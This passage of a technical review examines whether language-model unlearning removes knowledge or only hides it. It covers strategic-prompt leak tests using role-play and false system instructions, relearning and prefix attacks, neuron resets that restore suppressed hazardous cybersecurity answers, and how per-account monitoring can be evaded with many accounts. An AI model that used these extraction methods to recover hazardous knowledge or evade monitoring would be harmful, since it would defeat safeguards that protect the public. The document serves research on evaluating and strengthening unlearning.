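A second language model then sent each of these four models the 40 targeted questions in eight kinds of prompt, and rewrote and retried the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks. The table gives the percentage of leaks.

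| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Claimed authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| False system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
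| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The model leaked 87.5% of the time without unlearning, and the four unlearning methods lowered that by only 3 to 15 percentage points. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research post of 30 November 2026, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks for every method. A question that leaked badly under one method often didn't under another, and the correlations between the methods' scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. Prompts that expose leaks under one method may therefore be a poor test of another.

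Some of these leaks could not have been guesses. For example, the NPO model repeated, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style.

It is less clear how much the strategic prompts contributed. Direct questions produced leaks 80% of the time on average, slightly more than the 77% for all eight kinds of prompt together. Forget quality doesn't count leaks, so a model can score well on it and still answer the plain questions. To measure what the changed prompts added, we would need the leak rate for the original TOFU questions under the same judge, which Gupta and colleagues don't give.

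The judge is another weakness. One annotator checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's decision on seven. In one disagreement, the model had named an architect and a journalist as the parents of an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this wrong answer 0.74, which counted as revealing the right one. In another, a reply that did reveal the answer scored 0.19, just under the threshold. Seven agreements out of ten in a random sample would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 35% to 93%. The group instead chose these ten to cover every method and kind of prompt, so the true rate is even less certain.

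The study didn't test a retrained model with the strategic prompts, which would have shown how many leaks to expect from a model that knows nothing about the authors. That number could be substantial, because the judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with word overlap, and in the tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, replies from a smaller retrained model had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the forgotten answers. If the judge treats overlap as leakage, plausible guesses could often score above a threshold of 0.2.

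The study also covers only one small model and invented facts about two authors. RMU leaked the most in this study but removed most of the worst-case leakage in the larger model that Yüce and colleagues tested, which suggests that much may depend on the setup. They tuned every method separately and found that several older ones then did much better than earlier papers had reported.

### Other languages

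Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. They discarded one Japanese question after translating the questions back to check their meaning. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (3%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, and 2.5% in Chinese. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

These figures aren't comparable with the English ones, as the group acknowledges. A reply to a translated question counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3, and there was no judge to recognise a correct answer in other words. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with them, while a correct reply in German would share the names of people, books and cities. The differences between languages fit that explanation fairly well. The German rate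 was also exactly 10% for all four methods, even though their leakage in English was only weakly related. This suggests that the measure depended more on the language than on what each method had left in the model.

Weak ability in the other languages could produce the same result. The model learned about these authors in English and may have been unable to answer questions about them in Hindi even before unlearning. The study reports no results for the original model on the translated questions. If the original also leaked 3% of the time, the low rate would reflect facts that never became available in those languages, whereas an original rate of 60% would make it good evidence that forgetting in English carries over.

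Safeguards outside the model's parameters can fail when questions are translated. *ICCU*, which puts refusal rules in the prompt, compared its method with a classifier that screens questions. The classifier handled reworded questions well but did much worse on translated ones. ICCU's method stayed reliable because it matches questions to its rules with a model trained on many languages.

### Questions that take more than one step

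A question can depend on a forgotten fact without asking for it. If a model should forget that a man was a citizen of France, a tester can ask which continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark of such questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. They used six patterns of reasoning:

- following a chain of facts, as in the France example
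- applying a general rule to a particular case
- recognising a person or thing under another name
- finding what several things have in common
- ruling out alternatives
- reasoning backwards from a false consequence

They tested six unlearning methods on three models, and scored forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy from the original model:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}\right)$$

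The table shows some of the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The task vector method takes the parameter change that fine-tuning on the forget set would produce and subtracts it from the model's parameters. Attention shifting weakens the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

| Method | Direct | Chain | General rule | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
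| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Chain questions, the main type in earlier benchmarks that included multi-step questions, weren't consistently harder to defend against than direct ones. Elimination questions were a weak point for the first three methods, each of which scored lowest on them on Qwen3-14B. The negative scores mean that accuracy rose after unlearning, by more than half in one case.

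The model may answer one of these questions correctly even if it has forgotten the man's nationality. It may have learned separately that he was European, or it may guess. If the original model gets 90% of the continent questions right and a model that never knew the man's nationality would get 40% right, complete forgetting would score only 56. Elimination questions may be especially easy to guess because they narrow the choice. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* makes the related point that some tests teach the model new information while testing it.

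A high forgetting score can also mislead, because a model that can no longer reason will fail multi-step questions even if it still remembers the facts. PALU, which makes the model uncertain about the opening words of an answer, scored 93 for forgetting on the Wikidata facts, but it also halved the Llama model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99% of that reasoning ability but removed little of the targeted knowledge.

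### When retained facts imply the forgotten one

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied the reverse case, in which the forgotten fact is the conclusion of an inference from other facts. A model may stop saying that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still say that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

They chose 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia, that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they asked the model whether related statements were true, following links up to three steps from the subject, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these statements supported the forgotten fact, without using outside knowledge. The score is the average fall in this rating as a share of its value before unlearning, so 1 means the fact can no longer be inferred.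 For comparison, they computed the same score from the model's confidence in the forgotten fact alone.

In most runs, counting the related facts lowered the forgetting score by at least 20%, but these include runs that had forgotten almost nothing. In one, the score fell 83%, from 0.006 to 0.001. In the 12 runs where the direct score was above 0.5, counting the related facts lowered it by between 2% and 31%. Only two of those 12 runs left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Strong forgetting usually came with heavy damage to neighbouring facts, and this damage removed some of the support for inferring the answer. Wei and colleagues found that when the neighbouring facts survived, most of the supporting facts generally did too, so the answer could still be inferred.

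In one example, a model became uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and retained the fact that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those facts make it likely, but not certain, that the firm created Brookfield Place. Wei and colleagues therefore define forgetting by degree, as a limit on how strongly an adversary can infer the fact from everything the model retains.

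If a fact strictly follows from others, a developer can't keep it from users while the model still gives them all the others. Users can draw the conclusion from those premises themselves, so damaging the model's reasoning wouldn't help. The model has to withhold at least one of the premises, and if the fact follows from several independent sets of premises, it has to withhold at least one from each set.

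Whether making the model forget a premise behind a forgotten answer breaks the retain constraint depends on how the developer wrote the constraint. Suppose it lets the total loss on the 3,960 retained TOFU questions rise by 5%. At an average loss of 0.20, the total could rise by 39.6. Forgetting one premise might raise the loss on that question by 3, cutting the typical probability of a correct token by 95%. The model could then forget 13 premises within the limit. If each of the 40 forgotten answers had its own premise, forgetting all 40 premises would add 120 and exceed the limit. A tight limit on the loss for each question would prevent the model from forgetting even one premise. The developer could move the premises from the retain set to the forget set, but would then have to decide which true and harmless facts to give up.

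TOFU largely avoids this decision because it removes everything about an author at once. If a developer had to remove only Montenegro's genre, a retained answer about a prize for historical novels would reveal it.

Inferring a withheld answer from retained facts isn't a failure by the retraining standard, because a model trained without any statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano could still work that out from facts about its crater. That standard may be enough for someone who wants a document's influence removed, but not for someone whose address can be worked out from retained facts, or for a developer trying to keep dangerous instructions out of reach. Qian and colleagues note that researchers call the stricter goal of also blocking the deduction *deep unlearning*.

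### Does training on varied questions help?

The questions in TOFU have similar sentence structures, so training can lower the forget loss by suppressing the shared pattern. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concludes that training mostly does this, and that it affects keywords such as names less. The paper's remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the forget set in many sentence structures, leaving the keywords as what the examples have in common. This cut the structural similarity between the forget set and a set of similarly phrased questions from 0.45 to 0.22. However, the paper mainly tests the remedy on relearning rather than on reworded questions.

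The historical questions offer more direct evidence. Singh and colleagues trained on five wordings of each question and tested on others, so JensUn's worst-case score of zero applies to wordings that weren't used in training. But they got similar results from the same amount of training without the extra wordings, so the variety may not explain the score. The model also forgot the answers without refusing everything on the subject. Of 4,000 replies to related questions that it should still answer, 4.2% were refusals or broken text.

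Varied wording may matter more when the model first learns a fact. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on either one description of each fact or several paraphrases, then applied two unlearning algorithms with three choices of unlearning data. Facts learned from several paraphrases were consistently easier to remove. A developer can use this only by including paraphrases in the training data before anyone asks for a deletion.

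None of these experiments shows that training on new wordings protects against a new kind of question, and Wei and colleagues' results give reason for caution. They tested the model with questions to be answered "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and trained it either on plain sentences or on questions in that same format. Gradient ascent on all of Llama's parameters scored 0.16 for direct forgetting with sentences and 0.80 with questions. But the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answers stayed the same fell from 95% to 26%, probably because training on questions had taught the model to stop saying "Yes". A developer who adds varied questions to the forget set should therefore reserve whole formats or languages for the final test, as well as individual wordings.

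## Is the knowledge gone, or only the answer?

Most forget losses depend only on a model's outputs. A model that suppresses a fact can produce the same outputs as one that never learned it, and both then get the same loss, so the objective does not favor removing knowledge over suppressing it. Most of the evidence suggests that training usually suppresses it.

### Why suppression is the easier change

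Take a toy model that scores the right answer to a question as

$$\text{score} = k\,u + b$$

where k is how strongly the model stores the fact, u is how strongly its later layers read stored facts out, and b is an offset that pushes answers up or down. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score. If k is 4 and u is 1, a small change in u moves the score four times as far as the same change in k, so training mostly changes u. The table shows how much of the stored fact is left when small training steps have brought the score down to zero, with b starting at zero.

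| Starting point | Share of k left |
|---|---|
| One fact, k = 4, u = 1 | 97% |
| One fact, k = 1, u = 4 | 6% |
| Forty facts, each with its own k = 1, sharing u = 4 and b | 85% |

In the second row, erasing the fact takes the least change, so training nearly erases it. But a forget set contains many facts. When forty facts share u and b, a small change to u lowers all forty scores, while a change to one fact's k lowers only that fact's score. Training then mostly blocks the shared route to the output and leaves the facts stored. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also have stages that many answers pass through.

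In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning works this way. They built small models with known abilities so they could check how fine-tuning changed those abilities. One model counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could get these right by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

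In one study, fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying ability. It usually added a small change on top, called a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, often brought the old ability back. The study found the same pattern in language models trained on simple stories. These models were small, and the experiments covered fine-tuning in general, not unlearning.

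*Erase or Hide?* (2025) similarly reports that current unlearning methods tend to create new neurons that suppress private information, and do little to weaken the neurons that already encode it. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that becomes active on some inputs and adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations.

### Inside the unlearned models

RMU trains on a model's internal activations instead of its outputs, but its effect can still be partly reversed. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the original Zephyr-7B with the version that Li and colleagues had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous text, the RMU model added a large, meaningless pattern to its activations from the eighth layer onwards, and its replies turned to gibberish. When Arditi and Chughtai blocked this pattern, the model wrote coherent sentences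 again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. By Li and colleagues' figures, that would bring the biology score from 31% back to about 54%, compared with 64% before unlearning.

Arditi and Chughtai attribute the remaining loss to a deeper kind of unlearning. For example, the repaired model gave a fluent but wrong answer to a question about drug resistance in influenza that the original had answered correctly. But most of the remaining biology knowledge was probably hidden too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%, reversing 94% of the loss. Those examples could hardly have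 taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions on hazardous biology.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a broader study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines public models trained by various methods to forget the material behind WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

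On the usual test with the letters A to D, some of the models scored close to 25%. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers. With this method, 14 of the 23 models gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because clues in the answer options can help a model that lacks the knowledge. The researchers counted only questions that the original model answered correctly. It will have answered some of these correctly from clues alone, and the unlearned model can still use the same clues. WMDP has no retrained model for measuring how much the clues help.

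The experiments on individual neurons are more convincing. In several of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Because this copies something from the original model, it could in principle have put the knowledge back. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that facts usually depend on many neurons. According to 新智元, for 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model lose that one fact. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to have held several missing answers.

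The study found two main ways in which the models withhold answers. Some models have something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation, much as RMU does. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the layers near the output then suppress it. Training had made a group of neurons 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times with TAR. These neurons respond to all text, so the change may also explain some of the damage that gradient ascent and NPO do to other abilities.

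The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first on only 32% to 47% of the questions, which seems to place those models among the nine. When the researchers cancelled a single shift that unlearning had caused in the models' activity, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. 新智元 reports no comparable result for the rest of the nine. Their knowledge may be gone or hidden in some other way, or general damage may have made them fail the test.

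Removing the knowledge itself may look different from either kind of suppression. In one experiment, researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that had never learned who wrote the novel might well make the same guess.

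Similar evidence comes from models that write code. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested four methods for making such models stop using outdated functions from software libraries. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, distinguished outdated functions from current ones as well after unlearning as before, at every stage the researchers checked. A little further training also brought the outdated functions back, in two families of models and for two libraries.

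The probe result by itself doesn't show how much the models still knew. To avoid outdated functions, a model has to distinguish them from current ones, so any successful suppression would preserve that distinction. The return of the functions after further training is better evidence. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by testing unlearning methods on a two-layer network whose stored knowledge researchers can read directly from its weights.

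### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further and measures how quickly the targeted knowledge returns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies in which current unlearning methods failed after a few steps of this training.

The main difficulty is that further training may teach the answers afresh. If a tester trains a model on the sentence "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction", the model will learn her genre whether or not it knew it before. A fast return of the answers is informative only if a model without the knowledge would have taken longer to learn them, so the tester needs such a model for comparison.

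In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on texts in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage therefore came from what its parameters still contained, which its outputs did not show. The researchers got the same result with models trained to forget multiplication and division.

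A method that aims to match the retrained model's answers could do so almost perfectly and still leave the information in the model it changed.

Training on different facts from the ones in the test doesn't always solve the problem, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. Yet fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions. The model must have picked up patterns that the questions share. Better scores after a relearning test on TOFU could therefore come from those patterns instead of surviving knowledge.

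In the paper's relearning tests on models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, the knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the relearning text had the same format as the unlearning text. A slow return may therefore mean only that the tester chose a different format.

The paper extends the criticism to attacks that search for a string of tokens to put before each question. In the attack by Łucki and colleagues, a string of 100 tokens brought accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Specifying the right options for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers. But the search for the string used fewer than ten examples, so it seems unlikely that the string encoded the answers to more than a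 thousand questions that the search never saw.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids teaching the answers afresh. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly forgotten the date should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from chance variation in training. In mathematical terms, the parameters should have zero mutual information with the answer:

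$$I\big(U(\theta),\, Y\big) = 0$$

where Y is the answer to the question and U(θ) stands for the model's parameters after unlearning.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, the retraining can't teach the test answers. But if unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of answer, retraining should undo the habit for all the facts. Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which doesn't help if the information is gone.

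They tested three methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The facts covered historical dates, general exam subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test group had 157 questions. They limited the comparison to models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material, and measured the result as

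$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Lucky guesses raise this figure a little. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53% for the unlearned model. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would keep about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing, which is still far from removing the knowledge.

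Deeb and Roger often recovered the facts even when they had trained the model without a retain loss, the term meant to preserve its other abilities. The retain loss therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the information survives. It could still encourage training to suppress a fact rather than erase it, since weakening a stored fact may damage other answers that use the same features, while blocking the targeted questions need not.

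The results were different for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Those two may have come close to removing the facts completely, because a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. That would be a recovery rate of about 35% if the original model scored 90%.

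This is only one dataset, but it raises a doubt about TOFU, which also teaches its facts through fine-tuning. A method may remove facts that a model learned in a few passes over a small dataset and still fail to remove facts it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge for this reason.

They also checked that their test could detect information they knew was still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The unlearning did not change the first half, so the facts were still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining on some of them.

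A low recovery rate still wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

### Leaving the data out

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model, a developer can try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, using a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every document with at least two of these keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier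 reviewed the suspicious documents from the final stage of training and kept many of them.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Those 300 million tokens are equal to about 0.05% of the pretraining data, so someone with much more text and computing power might still succeed, but they would have to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge it already had.

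Filtering before training a new model added less than 1% to the training computation. A developer who wants to remove something from an existing model this way has to repeat the entire training run, which unlearning was meant to avoid. Filtering ahead of time also can't help with a deletion request that arrives later.

Another limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Perfect unlearning would have the same limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, helped with this. It disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text, so it adds suppression to a model that already lacks the knowledge. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

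### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' third model, which started from random parameters, suggests a way to remove knowledge from an existing model. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the existing model, then trains a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's output probabilities, a process called distillation. If those probabilities don't reveal the hidden knowledge, the fresh model has no way to acquire it.

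Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, an entropy method and RMU. In every case, the copy relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the unlearned model did, and some copies were almost as slow as a model trained without the material. But a copy can only be as good as the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy after RMU was 62% on problems the model should still solve and 6.8% on those it should not, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the entropy method. The copy of the RMU model also relearned faster than the other copies.

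Training a fresh copy is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged version of the unlearned model instead of a random one:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise and β sets the noise's scale. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting it to 1 leaves only noise. Values in between destroy part of the model, and distillation then repairs the damage. More damage gives better protection against relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

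Those savings come from experiments with small models on languages and arithmetic. The method also improved resistance to relearning on WMDP. For a large commercial model, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be far too much to spend on each deletion request. The cost would be easier to accept for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and could do the unlearning before distilling.

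### Keeping the knowledge in a separable place

More recent work aims to make removal easier by preparing for it during training. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that a developer can delete them later. Anthropic has since described a related method, GRAM, as a possible way to control who can access such knowledge. It has not tried GRAM on its largest models or in a full production run, and its tests measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs real tasks.

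Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor data filtering could separate them cleanly. In a small example from Shone and Dunlap's work, one neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama helps the model produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to weaken the first answer would also weaken the second.

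### When suppression is enough

People who can use a model only through a company's service can't retrain it or reset its neurons. The company can also screen questions and replies, and watch for people who keep asking about a forbidden subject. If the company only wants to keep the answer from users, the knowledge can stay in the model as long as no prompt extracts it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removing the knowledge is more than safety strictly requires. They favour removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure, and researchers have often overestimated it.

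Monitoring makes weak suppression more effective. If each reply has a 1% chance of leaking the answer, an attacker who gets 200 replies has an 87% chance of seeing a leak. Blocking the account after ten suspicious questions cuts that chance to about 10%. But an attacker with twenty accounts can still get 200 replies, which raises the chance back to 87%, so the company also has to recognise related accounts. Suppression must also work reasonably well before monitoring is added. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested revealed most of the targeted answers even when asked directly.

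Suppression is no longer enough if users can change the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which could bring back suppressed knowledge even if the customers don't intend it. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can change them freely, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that relies on suppression therefore has to protect the parameters from theft and reconsider its safeguards if it decides to publish the model.

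If suppression is enough, a developer may not need to change the model's parameters. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as agents, contrasts unlearning through training, which can severely damage general ability, with methods that intervene while the model is running. Those methods preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge inside the model, which matters much less when only the developer can access the parameters. The developer will often need controls outside the parameters anyway, because a model with a search tool can look up answers for its users even if the knowledge has been removed from its parameters.
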